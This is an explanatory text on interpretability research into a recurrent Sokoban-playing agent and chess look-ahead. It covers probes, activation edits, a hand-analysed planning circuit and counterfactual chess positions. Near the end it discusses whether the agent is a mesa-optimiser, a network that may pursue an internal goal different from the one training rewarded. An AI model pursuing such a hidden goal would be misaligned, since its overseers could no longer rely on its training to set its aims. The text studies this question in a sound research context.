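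Most of this work concerns the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that a DeepMind team introduced in 2019. It is convolutional, so it repeats the same small computation at every square and its activations stay lined up with the board. It is also recurrent, so it keeps activations from one move to the next. The version discussed here has three layers, and the whole stack runs three times, called ticks, before each move.

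The DRC is "model-free", meaning that it has no built-in simulator of Sokoban and no search procedure, and learns only from rewards. It receives +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, +10 for finishing the level and a small penalty for every move. Bush and colleagues trained theirs on 900,000 levels from *boxoban levels* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2018), a public collection with four boxes and four targets per level. The trained agent solved 97.3 per cent of new levels from the same collection.

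The other main study is *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024). In both studies, the labels for the main probes come from the agent's own later moves. A solver's plan is still useful for measuring a level's difficulty and defining the best play.

### The solver's plan and the agent's plan

In the small level below, the player (P) has to push one box (B) onto one target (T), and the only walls are around the edge.

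```
5  .  .  .  .  .
4  .  .  .  T  .
3  .  .  .  .  .
2  P  B  .  .  .
1  .  .  .  .  .
   a  b  c  d  e
```

Taufeeque and colleagues solved their levels with A*, a standard search method. For each position it reaches, A* adds the number of moves made so far to an estimate of how many are still needed, and it always continues from the position with the lowest total. Their estimate is the sum of the distances from each box to its nearest target, counted in horizontal and vertical steps. One push moves one box by one square, so the estimate is never too high, which guarantees that A* finds a shortest solution.

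At the start of the small level, the estimate is 2 + 2 = 4. Pushing the box right gives 1 move made and an estimated 3 to go, a total of 4. Stepping down gives 1 + 4 = 5, so A* continues from the push first. The shortest solution takes six moves: right, right, down, right, up, up. The initial estimate is two moves too low because it leaves out the walk around the box.

Suppose the agent pushes the box up first instead: down, right, up, up, left, up, right, right. This also solves the level, but takes eight moves. The two solutions give different answers to the question of which way a box will next leave each square:

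| Square | Solver's plan | Agent's later moves |
|---|---|---|
| b2 | Right | Up |
| c2 | Right | Never |
| d2 | Up | Never |
| d3 | Up | Never |
| b3 | Never | Up |
| b4 | Never | Right |
| c4 | Never | Right |
| The other 18 | Never | Never |

A probe that reads the agent's plan perfectly would be right on all 25 squares when scored against the agent's later moves, but wrong on seven when scored against the solver. Its accuracy against the solver would still be 72 per cent. The F1 scores for "up" and "right" would both be 0, because the probe never predicts either label where the solver's solution has it. The F1 score for "never" would be 18/21 = 0.86, making the average over the three labels 0.29.

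A second probe might ignore the agent's plan and work out the shortest solution from the layout of the level. Its scores are the reverse:

| Probe | Average F1, solver labels | Average F1, agent labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the agent's plan | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Works out the shortest solution | 1.00 | 0.29 |

A researcher who relied on solver labels would therefore throw away the probe that reads the plan and keep the one that doesn't.

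Real agents depart from the solver's plan too. Taufeeque and colleagues found a level where their agent pushes one box onto a target, pushes it off, puts a second box there, and repeats this indefinitely. Bush and colleagues removed a wall partway through some levels to open a shorter route for a box. The arrows switched to the new route in three of the five examples shown and stayed on the old one in the other two.

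Even a perfectly trained agent might choose a different plan from the solver's. In both studies, training multiplied each reward by 0.97 for every move of delay, so early rewards were worth more. Placing one box on move 5 instead of move 25 adds about 0.4 to the total discounted reward. If this delays the end of a 30-move solution by one move, the delay subtracts about 0.17 with the rewards that Taufeeque and colleagues used. The longer solution therefore earns more discounted reward, but A* would not return it. Some levels also have several equally short solutions, and A* returns only one of them.

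Labels from the agent's later moves can be just as misleading when the agent changes its plan. If the agent in the small level first planned to take the six-move route and then switched, a probe that correctly decoded the first plan would score only 0.29.

A probe can accurately predict an agent's future actions even if the agent has no plan. After training, Bush and colleagues' agent always takes the action it scores highest, and Sokoban involves no chance, so the board and the activations determine everything the agent will do. The probes have to be small because a large one could work out the future actions itself.

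### What the probes recover

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, how the agent will next step onto it (up, down, left, right or never) and how a box will next leave it, as in the small level. The labels change during the game. For instance, the label for b2 becomes "never" once the box has left b2 for the last time.

The agent never visits most squares again, and a probe that always answered "never" would have a high accuracy. Bush and colleagues therefore averaged the F1 scores of the five labels. They compared probes on the activations with probes on the raw board, using either a single square or the 3×3 block around it as input. For the final layer, their scores for the separate labels give these averages:

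| Property | Input to probe | Activations | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next step onto the square | One square | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent's next step onto the square | 3×3 block | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Next push off the square | One square | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Next push off the square | 3×3 block | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The single-square comparison is weaker evidence of a plan than it looks, because part of the gap reflects access to information about the rest of the board. The raw-board probe's input shows only whether the square contains a wall, a box, a target or the agent, not whether a target lies to the left or right. The network passes information between squares, so its activations for the same square can contain information from all over the board.

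The 3×3 comparison is fairer but has a smaller version of the same problem. A better baseline would be a simple program that draws a route from each box to a nearby target, or the A* solution. If the A* solution already predicted the agent's pushes with an F1 of 0.8, a probe score of 0.87 would close only about a third of the gap to a perfect score. The most informative squares would be those where the agent's later moves differ from the solver's plan, such as the seven in the small level.

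The failure of one set of probes gives some support to the successful ones. Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of actions in order. They trained probes on a whole layer to predict the action 1, 2 and up to 10 moves ahead. These probes had 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as the single-square probes, but did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. So linear probes can't extract just any fact about the agent's future, but they work when what they predict matches the way the network seems to organise its plan, square by square.

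Deciding what to test is a large part of the work. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it planned. The teams had no internet access and were not shown the study by Bush and colleagues. On average they recovered 8.33 of that study's 11 main findings, doing better on probing than on interventions. Other AI research systems recovered between 6 and 19 per cent of the findings, and Du and Chung attribute this partly to those systems choosing unsuitable probe targets early on.

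The arrows are also an incomplete plan. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that they don't show the order in which the agent will push the boxes. The wrong order can make a level unsolvable. If two boxes will cross the same square, the label covers only the first. Still, the team's box-direction probe predicted more than 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps ahead.

### Making the agent take the longer route

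To test whether the agent uses the information the probes read, Bush and colleagues built levels with one short route and one long one, so they knew which was better without a solver. In 25 levels, the agent had to walk to the part of the board with the boxes and targets. In another 25, three boxes stood next to targets and the fourth could be pushed to a target by either route. Rotating and reflecting the levels gave 200 of each kind. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route.

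As in the Othello edits with mine/yours probes, the intervention adds a probe's weights for a label to the activations, here those of a single square. Bush and colleagues added the "never" weights to the squares on the short route at every step. At the start of the long route, they added the weights for the direction they wanted, until the agent or box had set off that way. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The success rates, in per cent, with random directions for comparison, were:

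| Layer | Agent routes, probe | Agent routes, random | Box routes, probe | Box routes, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The agent-route figure of 98.8 per cent is the highest, but the box-route result in the same layer is better evidence. The 27.8 per cent for random directions is an average over five attempts, with a standard deviation of 37.9. For the results to vary that much, at least one random direction must have sent the agent the long way round in more than two-thirds of the levels. With only two routes available, anything that steers the agent away from the short one may be enough to make it take the long one.

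This explanation fits a further experiment, in which Bush and colleagues left the short route alone and edited only the start of the long one. Success fell much more for agent routes than for box routes. They suggest that the agent plans its own walking largely by avoiding squares marked "never". For box routes, random directions hardly ever worked in the final layer, so the 80.6 per cent is hard to explain as general disruption.

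They also tried to improve the agent's play, which is harder to do by accident. In 200 other levels, a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor. The agent did this every time and solved none of the levels. Adding the probe's direction for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the first box aside, let it solve levels it had failed. At the second layer, though, adding the direction for pushing the box did no better than adding random directions.

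### Editing plans in ordinary levels

Handcrafted levels with two clear routes are easier to steer than ordinary ones. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore ran their interventions on the hardest levels in the public collection. They trained similar probes on all three layers together and made an edit that adjusts its own size. If *h* is the activations and *p* the probe's weights for the desired direction, then

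*h*′ = *h* + max(0, α − *h* · *p*) *p* / ‖*p*‖²

The edit is the smallest change that raises the probe's score to α. If the score is 4 and α is 30, the edit raises it by 26, and if the score is already above 30, the edit leaves it unchanged. The scores for the other directions are also set to zero. The causal effect is the percentage of edits after which the agent did what the edited probe predicted.

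| Probe | F1 (%) | Average effect (%) | Best-case effect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The average and best-case effects count failures differently. Each edit is meant to send a box in one of the three directions it was not going to move. The average effect counts each of the three edits as a separate attempt. The best-case effect counts the situation as a success if at least one edit works without getting the box stuck in an obvious way. An agent that always followed exactly one of the three edits would have an average effect of 33 per cent and a best-case effect of 100 per cent.

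The best-case measure is more generous because the agent seemed to resist edits that would have made the level unsolvable, such as pushing a box against a wall when its target was elsewhere. An agent that checks its plans should resist these edits, so counting each refusal as a failure would understate the evidence that it plans. But the best-case measure also gives a meaningless edit three chances to succeed, and a random comparison would need the same three chances, so 49.3 per cent is the safer figure.

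A probe's accuracy is again a poor guide to whether the agent uses the information it detects. The probe for which box comes next was much less accurate than the one for boxes but slightly more accurate than the one for the agent's direction. Yet editing the agent's activations along it hardly ever worked.

The 7.1 per cent for agent direction is far lower than the 98.8 per cent that Bush and colleagues found. Differences between the levels probably explain most of the gap. In the handcrafted levels, the only choice was which way to walk. In an ordinary level, the agent usually walks somewhere to push a particular box, and changing one step leaves the plan for that box intact. Taufeeque and colleagues also edited activations only at the square where the agent or box was at the time, so the rest of the activations still contained the old plan.

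Taufeeque and colleagues found support for this reading in a small level they designed, with one box next to a target and two equally good paths for the agent. Without any edit, the agent took three steps to the right, turned round and went left. When they edited the agent's direction on the first step, it followed the chosen path to the end. Editing the agent's direction can therefore work when the plan for the box leaves the walking route open. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later obtained stronger effects by editing individual channels of the network instead of using probes (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025).

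### More time to think

A network that works out a plan step by step should do better with more time. Researchers can give the DRC more time by making it stand still at the start of a level while its layers keep running. Bush and colleagues did this for five moves, or 15 ticks, in 1,000 episodes, and the probes' F1 scores rose over those ticks.

This shows that the arrows came closer to what the agent eventually did, but not that they came closer to a good solution, because the labels record the agent's actions whether or not its plan was good. A separate check is whether the agent solves the level under the game's rules. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six extra thinking steps raised their agent's success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7 percentage points, although 2.2 per cent of levels went from solved to unsolved.

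In the levels that the agent failed without six extra thinking steps but solved with them, it had been placing its first box about four moves too early. The extra time seems to stop it from making a push that looks good but makes the level unsolvable.

Bush and colleagues tested this with the blocked-corridor design, changing only the corridor's length. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed zero, one, two and three thinking steps for corridors 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares long, respectively. A route that has to grow back from the far end of the corridor would predict this pattern. A rule of thumb about the nearby squares would not, because the tempting mistake at the entrance is the same at every length. In the paper's examples, the arrows extend backwards from the far box, and the agent's first move changes once the arrows reach the entrance.

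Taufeeque and colleagues used the A* solutions to make a similar comparison on ordinary levels. They grouped levels by how many thinking steps the agent needed before it first solved them. Levels that needed more steps tended to have longer shortest solutions. Extra time also helped a smaller DRC, with one layer and one tick per move, but the shortest solutions to the additional levels it solved weren't any longer. Taufeeque and colleagues published their A* solutions, which saves other researchers between a few seconds and 15 minutes of processor time per level.

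Solution length is one measure of difficulty. Another is the number of positions A* has to expand, where expanding a position means generating every position one move away from it. A long corridor with one obvious route has a long solution but needs few expansions. If a box is close to its target but on the wrong side of a wall, the distance estimate is much too low, and A* may expand a huge number of positions before it finds a way around. Thinking time did not track the number of expansions.

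This suggests that the DRC does not search the way A* does. The result fits a network that builds a route a few squares at a time and takes more ticks for longer routes. But it doesn't rule out search in general, because a search with a better distance estimate would expand different positions. Taufeeque and colleagues also looked for a separate value for each competing plan and didn't find one. They conclude, with low confidence, that the agent does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value.

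Bush and colleagues describe the behaviour they saw as search. In their examples, arrows grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and sometimes a longer route replaces an impossible one. In one level, the agent at first planned to push a box down into a corridor, but this would have blocked its way to the only place from which it could push the box onwards. The rules confirm that this plan fails, and the arrows changed within a few ticks. Bush and colleagues designed these levels to make such changes easy to see, so the examples show that the agent can revise a bad plan, but not how often it does.

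The disagreement is partly about what "plan" means. For Bush and colleagues, an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. Taufeeque and colleagues call any sequence of future actions a plan and reserve "search" for choosing among several. The interventions support the claim that the agent has a plan and uses it, but the evidence that it compares complete alternatives is much weaker.

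### Pacing

The agent also gets extra time to compute without being forced to stand still. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it sometimes walks in a loop and returns to where it started without touching a box. Each move loses the agent 0.1 points and the loop leaves the board unchanged, so no shortest solution contains one, and the loop just looks like bad play when compared with the solver's plan.

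The agent made 13,702 loops on medium-difficulty levels, mostly starting within the first five moves. To test whether it used loops to work on its plan, the researchers compared steps inside loops with steps at the same point in other episodes. On hard levels, the box-direction probe had an F1 of only 51 per cent when a loop began, compared with 68 per cent at the matching steps. It then improved by 0.96 percentage points per step during loops and by 0.60 elsewhere. So the agent tended to loop when its plan was poor, and the plan improved faster during loops.

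That comparison is only a correlation, but two interventions back it up. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start, in which it computes without moving, removed about 75 per cent of the early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels. That standing still was such a good substitute suggests the loops serve to give the agent time to compute.

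In a third experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues trained new agents that could choose to do nothing. The penalty was always 0.1 for moving and between 0.05 and 0.1 for doing nothing. Agents stood still more often when the penalty for it was smaller, but the total number of steps they spent looping or standing still stayed roughly the same. Some loops remained, and a few of them are probably accidents.

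The network doesn't seem to clearly represent when the agent is pacing in a loop. A probe for this had an F1 of 31 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for always answering yes.

Pacing also affects the agent-direction labels, though not the box-direction labels, since a loop moves no boxes. The agent-direction labels record the agent's next step onto each square, even if that step is part of a loop. A probe that correctly read the agent's intended route to the next box would therefore be marked wrong on those squares. This may be one reason both studies found the agent's direction harder to predict than the boxes', though it can explain less in the work of Taufeeque and colleagues, who left the first five moves of each episode out of their probe data.

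## Testing a claimed planning circuit in Sokoban

A probe can show that a network's activations contain a plan, but not how the network computed it. A claim about a circuit specifies which weights build the plan and what each group of them does, which gives researchers more to check. The weights are the same on every level, so a correct description should hold on all of them. And if certain weights are supposed to compute where a box will be after a push, the rules of Sokoban determine the correct answer.

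Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, described such a circuit in the DRC that the 2024 study had trained and probed. (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* is the conference version of this work.) Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one activation for every square of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and sorted them into groups:

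| What the channels represent | Number |
|---|---|
| Future box moves in one direction | 20 |
| Future agent moves in one direction | 10 |
| Future moves in several directions | 29 |
| The agent's next action | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| Unknown | 21 |

The first three groups make up the 59 "path channels". A "box right" channel, for example, is active on the squares from which the agent will later push a box to the right. A chain of active squares forms a route, like the arrows from the earlier probes.

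The channels also distinguish moves that are coming soon from later ones, which the arrows left out. The network has short-term channels for roughly the next 10 moves and long-term channels for moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. When one box has to cross a square going right and a second box later crosses the same square going down, the second box's move first appears only in a long-term channel. It shifts to a short-term channel once the first box has gone past.

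People who label channels by looking at activations may see what they hope to see, so the researchers also tried to predict each channel's activations with a linear regression. When the regression used only what was on the board at the time, its predictions for box channels had an average correlation of 0.21 with the real activations. Adding the agent's future moves raised this to 0.66. It also raised the correlation for the unlabelled channels from 0.16 to 0.40, so some of those probably carry information about the plan too.

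### Editing and erasing the plan

If the labels are right, changing a channel should change the agent's moves in a predictable way. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on 10,000 moves. They counted an edit as successful if it could make the agent take any of the alternative actions, and compared the results with the best-case scores of the earlier probes:

| What they edited | Channels (%) | Earlier probe (%) |
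|---|---|---|
| Box moves | 86.3 ± 2.1 | 82.5 ± 2.5 |
| Agent moves | 53.2 ± 2.1 | 20.7 ± 0.7 |

The improvement for box moves is small, and the two ranges overlap. The improvement for agent moves is much larger. The 53.2 per cent figure may be an underestimate, because the agent channels only matter when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the researchers didn't exclude positions where it was. However, both columns use the generous measure, and the channels have no score on the stricter average, where the probes did much worse. Edits to the next-action channels worked about 99 per cent of the time, but those channels come just before the output, so this is little evidence of planning.

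The researchers also tested where the network stores its plan between moves, using an ablation, which removes part of a network to see what gets worse. For a chosen group of channels, they replaced the activations carried over from earlier moves with those the network would have computed from the previous board alone, starting with an empty memory. This removed from those channels any information the network had built up over several steps, but kept whatever it could compute in one.

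Erasing the memory of the 59 path channels cut the share of medium-difficulty levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. Because erasing more channels should do more damage whatever they contain, the researchers also erased a random 37 of the path channels. This cut the solve rate by 41.3 per cent, about four times the drop from erasing the 37 non-path channels.

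This is good evidence that the plan is mostly in the path channels, but it doesn't show that the other 37 channels are unimportant. A channel that marks the targets would pass this test easily, since the network can recompute the targets' locations from the board.

### Moving a path one square at a time

The weights between channels come in small grids called kernels. A 3×3 kernel computes a new activation for each square from the old activations on that square and its eight neighbours. If the left-hand neighbour has the largest weight, the kernel copies activation one square to the right.

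The rules require this rightward copying from a kernel that extends a "box right" path forwards, because a box pushed right from square b ends up on c, and the next push right starts from c. A kernel that works backwards from the target should copy activation to the left, because a box pushed right onto a target on f must come from e, and before that from d.

Suppose there is a wall on a, a box on b and a target on f. The network first marks the two ends of the route, b and e. (The numbers here are simplified, and the real activations aren't exactly 0 or 1.)

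| "Box right" activation | a (wall) | b (box) | c | d | e | f (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Copied one square right | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copied one square left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop signals | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two ends meet after one round, and the total marks exactly the four squares from which the agent has to push. The extension kernels don't take walls or targets into account, so by themselves they would extend the path into both. Taufeeque and colleagues found that other channels, and the weights applied to the board input, supply the negative values that prevent this. Another set of kernels makes the path turn by copying activation from one direction's channel to another's. Their weights are smaller, so paths tend to run straight until something blocks them.

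The kernels that turn a box's route into instructions for the agent can also be checked against the rules. To push a box down, the agent has to stand on the square above it. The kernel from one "box down" channel to an "agent down" channel shifts the activation one square up, as the rule requires.

The channels are offset from the board, some by as much as two squares, so the researchers had to estimate each channel's offset before they could say which way a kernel moves anything. They tried 25 possible offsets and kept the one that best fitted the activations. Since they didn't use the kernels to choose it, the kernels could still have turned out to point the wrong way.

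The more serious complication is that the neat patterns are averages over many kernels. When the researchers plotted the individual kernels that link "box down" channels, many showed the expected pattern but most did not. The average may still be the right description, because the network adds the kernels' effects together. But nobody could predict what a single kernel does from its label, and the leftover weights may have effects that the description omits.

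### Blocked paths and rival paths

A route that grows forwards from a box may run into a dead end. The circuit then uses the same kernels to erase the last few squares so that another route can take over. The obstacle produces negative activation at the end of the route, and the backward kernel copies that activation towards the box.

*Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of conference slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, shows a planned route that runs into a wall. When the researchers removed the negative activations, the agent ignored the wall. In a broader test, they made negative activations positive and checked whether the neighbouring part of the plan stopped weakening. It did in 85.1 per cent of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9 per cent for short-term ones. They note that negative activations in short-term channels also serve other purposes, such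 as choosing between directions. Excluding those cases should raise the short-term figure, but they haven't reported doing so.

Choosing between directions matters when two routes are equally good. In one test level, the agent could push a box down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes appeared in the activations at first, which is correct, since both solve the level. But the agent can't push the box both ways from its starting square, so it has to drop one of the routes.

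The researchers found that the short-term box channels strengthen themselves and weaken the channels for other directions. A simplified version would be:

down′ = 2 × down − right

right′ = 2 × right − down

with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1. If "down" starts at 0.6 and "right" at 0.5, they become 0.7 and 0.4, then 1 and 0.1, then 1 and 0. Without the subtracted terms, both would rise to 1 and stay there. The real network behaved in the same way. Normally one route won within a couple of moves, but when the researchers set the kernels between "box down" and "box right" to zero, both routes stayed active.

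In the simplified version, an exact tie would last forever. The network avoids this because "down" strengthens itself slightly more than "right" does. Long-term channels aren't part of the competition, so a later move from a square can stay planned while a different move from the same square comes first.

This is the cleanest test of the circuit because the researchers changed particular weights and got the particular failure that their description predicts, though on only one level. They also examined four more networks trained from different random starting weights. All had short-term and long-term path channels and kernels that extend paths in both directions, and most had the expected pattern of competition. The researchers labelled these networks with an automatic method, which had an F1 of 73.7 per cent at finding the hand-labelled path channels in the original network. The replication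 covers the patterns in the weights, and the researchers did not report repeating the ablations on the new networks.

### Making the circuit work on bigger boards

A description of a circuit ought to explain its failures. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues had found that the network could solve simple zigzag levels up to 15×15 but none from 16×16 upwards, however long they let it think. (To run it on big boards at all, they replaced its last part, which only accepts 10×10 input, with a probe for the next action.)

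The failure is visible in the path channels, where the activation weakens as a route gets longer and fades out before the two ends meet. If each extension kept 80 per cent of the activation, 11 per cent would be left after 10 squares and almost nothing after 30. Multiplying the kernels by 1.2 would raise the share kept at each step to 96 per cent, leaving 66 per cent after 10 squares and 29 per cent after 30. Multiplying by 1.4 would raise it to 112 per cent, so the activation would grow with every step and a wrong route would be very hard to erase.

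This is roughly what happened when Taufeeque and colleagues scaled up the kernels that pass activations between layers and from one tick to the next. With a factor of 1.2, the network solved zigzag levels up to 25×25 and a 40×40 level it had previously failed. With a factor of 1.4, its plan for the 40×40 level got stuck in a loop and the activations elsewhere became chaotic.

The repair is impressive because the network had only trained on 10×10 boards. But scaling only the kernels of the path channels didn't work as well as scaling all the kernels that update the activations. If the path channels alone extended routes, the narrower change should have been enough, so something outside them seems to help.

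### A cost that the circuit doesn't count

Each move subtracts 0.1 points from the reward, so an agent that chose routes by expected reward would prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal routes.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in a level with two routes to the target, a 7-square route on the right and a 13-square route on the left. They wrote both routes into the network's activations at the start, leaving a gap of two squares in each. The network chose the longer route, although the six extra moves lowered the score by 0.6 points. When they left a gap of three squares in the long route and two in the short one, the network chose the short one.

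The network seems to favour whichever route connects to the target first, and the strength of the activation doesn't depend on the route's length. Routes grow at about one square per step, so the shorter one usually connects first, and the agent normally behaves as if it were counting moves. An artificial starting point was needed to distinguish favouring the first route to connect from favouring the shortest.

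They may also differ on ordinary levels. In the small level from the previous section, both the six-move and the eight-move solution push the box four times and turn one corner. The eight-move solution scores 0.2 points less because the agent walks further around the box. Since the box routes are equally long, competition between box channels alone would not favor the six-move solution. Comparing many such pairs would show whether some other part of the network responds to walking distance.

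The network has information about the penalty for moves. Its value output probably depends on how many squares are active in the path channels. The mismatch is between the reward and whatever mechanism picks the route.

### Is it search?

Researchers studying this agent have disagreed about what to call it, and one team has given different answers. *Pacing outside the box*, a post that accompanied the 2024 study, called the agent a mesa-optimiser. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced this term in 2019 for a trained network that pursues a goal by internal reasoning. That goal may differ from the one its training rewarded. The post's evidence was that the agent does better with more time to think. One commenter asked whether the extra time might only let the network recognise more complicated patterns, as extra layers would, without any search.

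In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues doubted that the agent searches, partly because they had found no separate values for competing plans. They had looked for such values by training probes on single squares to predict the network's value output. The probes explained between 41 and 79 per cent of the variance in that output, depending on the layer, but did not reveal separate values for different plans.

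The circuit partly answers this by showing that there are competing plans, at least for short stretches, and that certain weights select between them. The earlier probes were badly suited to finding these plans because they return only one direction for each square, so they can't show two routes leaving the same square. They were also trained to predict the value output, so they were unlikely to pick out the strength of a path channel, which isn't an estimate of future reward.

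On this basis, *Interpreting learned search* presents the agent as a mesa-optimiser with an internal value function. Taufeeque and colleagues use more careful wording elsewhere, referring to a "planning-like algorithm" in the abstract of the conference version and to "sort of a value function" in their slides.

Activation strength resembles a value in that it falls when a route hits an obstacle and determines which route survives. However, it ignores a penalty the agent incurs, and a worse route can win by being finished sooner. This last point doesn't rule out search. Breadth-first search, a standard search algorithm, extends every route one step at a time and returns the first to arrive, without assigning a value to any plan. Bush and colleagues had compared the agent to a parallel version of bidirectional search, which works from the start and the goal at once, and the kernels fit that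 description well.

"Optimiser" is a stronger word, but it can be applied even to a simpler network that has no alternative routes to compare. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a forerunner of the Sokoban project, a network that marks the route through mazes without loops, where only one route exists. Changes in its output over time suggest that it spreads negative values from dead ends and positive values from the two endpoints until only the route is left. The post calls this "technically a learned optimizer" but adds that the range of goals it can pursue is very limited.

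The Sokoban agent does more, since it has to choose among routes. There is evidence that it searches for a way to get each box to a target, but much less evidence that it compares the results of different complete solutions, which is what people usually worry about when they discuss mesa-optimisers.

### What the circuit doesn't explain

The 21 unlabelled channels are the most obvious gap. Taufeeque and colleagues call them not very useful in one place, but in another say they are sometimes important, especially on harder levels. They think these channels hold rules of thumb that affect the agent's moves only by strengthening or weakening routes in the path channels.

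Some of the agent's behaviour is also unexplained. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first to save walking, but the researchers don't know how it decides when to switch. Moving its starting position by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change which plan it chooses even when this doesn't affect the best solution.

These gaps matter because much of Sokoban's difficulty comes from boxes getting in each other's way. The circuit plans for each box separately, and a route that works for one box may block another.

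The corner-turning kernels also leave out a rule. To turn a box from moving right to moving up, the agent must reach the square below it. If that square is a wall, the turn is impossible, but a kernel that only copies activation between path channels can't check this. The agent sometimes catches such problems. In the example from Bush and colleagues' study, it dropped a plan that would have cut it off from the square it needed to push from. One could look for the part of the network responsible by taking levels with a corner in the box's route, adding a wall where the agent would have to stand, and seeing which channels send negative activation to the turn.

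## Changing a chess position to test for look-ahead

In the Othello experiments, researchers edited a network's activations. They can instead edit the position that the network receives. Chess researchers have done this to test for look-ahead, where a network's choice of move depends on moves that would come later in the game. For example, a network might choose a sacrifice that leads to checkmate. A small change to the position that prevents the checkmate should make the sacrifice much less likely if the network chose it because of the checkmate, but should make little difference if the network chose it because it resembles other good sacrifices.

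A counterfactual position, as researchers call the edited version, has to meet four requirements:

- It is legal.
- It differs from the original in one respect.
- It has a different best move, and an engine or solver confirms this.
- It leaves shallow cues nearly intact, such as how many pieces each side has and which of them are under attack.

### Good and bad edits to one position

In the position below, capital letters are White's pieces, N is a knight, and White is to move.

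```
8  .  .  .  .  .  b  r  k
7  p  .  .  .  .  .  p  p
6  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
5  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
4  .  .  .  R  .  N  .  .
3  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
2  .  .  .  .  .  P  P  P
1  .  .  .  .  .  .  K  .
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
```

White plays the knight to g6 with check. Black's king has nowhere to go, so Black has to take the knight with the h-pawn. This opens the h-file, and White mates with the rook on h4. The puzzle that Jenner and colleagues used as their main example has the same three moves.

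Suppose we move Black's bishop one square, from f8 to e7. The bishop now guards h4, so Black can answer the rook's check by taking the rook, and the sacrifice simply loses a knight. Both sides have the same pieces as before, the knight still gives check on g6, and the same pawn can still take it. This is a good edit. Several others look just as reasonable but fail:

| Edit | Problem |
|---|---|
| Move White's knight to f7 | Black is in check on White's turn, which is illegal |
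| Add a black pawn on h6 | It blocks the h-file, but no game can reach this position, because the pawn must have come from g7 or h7 and both squares still have their original pawns |
| Replace the bishop with a queen on e7 | The queen guards h4, but Black also has more material and threatens mate on e1 |
| Move the bishop to d6 | The bishop attacks White's knight, but the same three moves still give mate |
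| Add a black pawn on f7 | Black can take the knight without opening the h-file, but the extra guard on g6 is an obvious cue |

Even the good edit changes more than one fact, because a bishop on e7 attacks different squares from a bishop on f8. Nearly every edit in chess has side effects like this, so a result is more convincing if it holds for several edits.

The engine check matters because a network's preferred move can change even when the best move stays the same. Lin and colleagues found an example in the position where White can mate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. Removing White's own pawn on g2 doesn't affect the mate, but it raised the network's probability for the mating move from 28.8 to 91.7 per cent.

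### Puzzles with one winning line

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions in which look-ahead was likely and in which they knew what line to look for. They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess. Each has one winning move and comes with a principal variation, the sequence of best moves for both sides. They counted every turn by either player as a move, so the "third move" is the player's second. They then used Leela Chess Zero's policy network and a much weaker network to discard most of the puzzles:

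- Puzzles that were too easy. They dropped a puzzle if the weak network gave more than 10 per cent to any of the player's correct moves.
- Puzzles that Leela failed. They dropped a puzzle if Leela gave less than 50 per cent to any of those moves.
- Puzzles with an unclear reply. They dropped a puzzle if the weak network gave less than 50 per cent to the opponent's best reply, because the third move would then depend on what the opponent chose.

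About 22,500 puzzles were left, or 2.5 per cent. Most of the others were too easy.

They dropped the puzzles that Leela failed because they didn't know which line to test for, as they explain in the conference version of the paper. When Leela solves a puzzle, its activations should contain the correct line if it looks ahead at all. When it fails, it may be following any one of many wrong lines.

### Finding edits automatically

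For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred edits by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving some other piece to an empty square. They discarded illegal positions and kept an edit only if

- Leela's probability for the original best move fell below 10 per cent
- the weak network's preference for that move hardly fell
- Leela's value output did not rise much, since the edit might then have created an even better move, such as taking a queen.

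From the remaining edits, they chose the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities least. The weak network therefore helps detect edits that change shallow cues. For example, it would probably react to an extra pawn guarding g6, so this step would tend to reject that edit.

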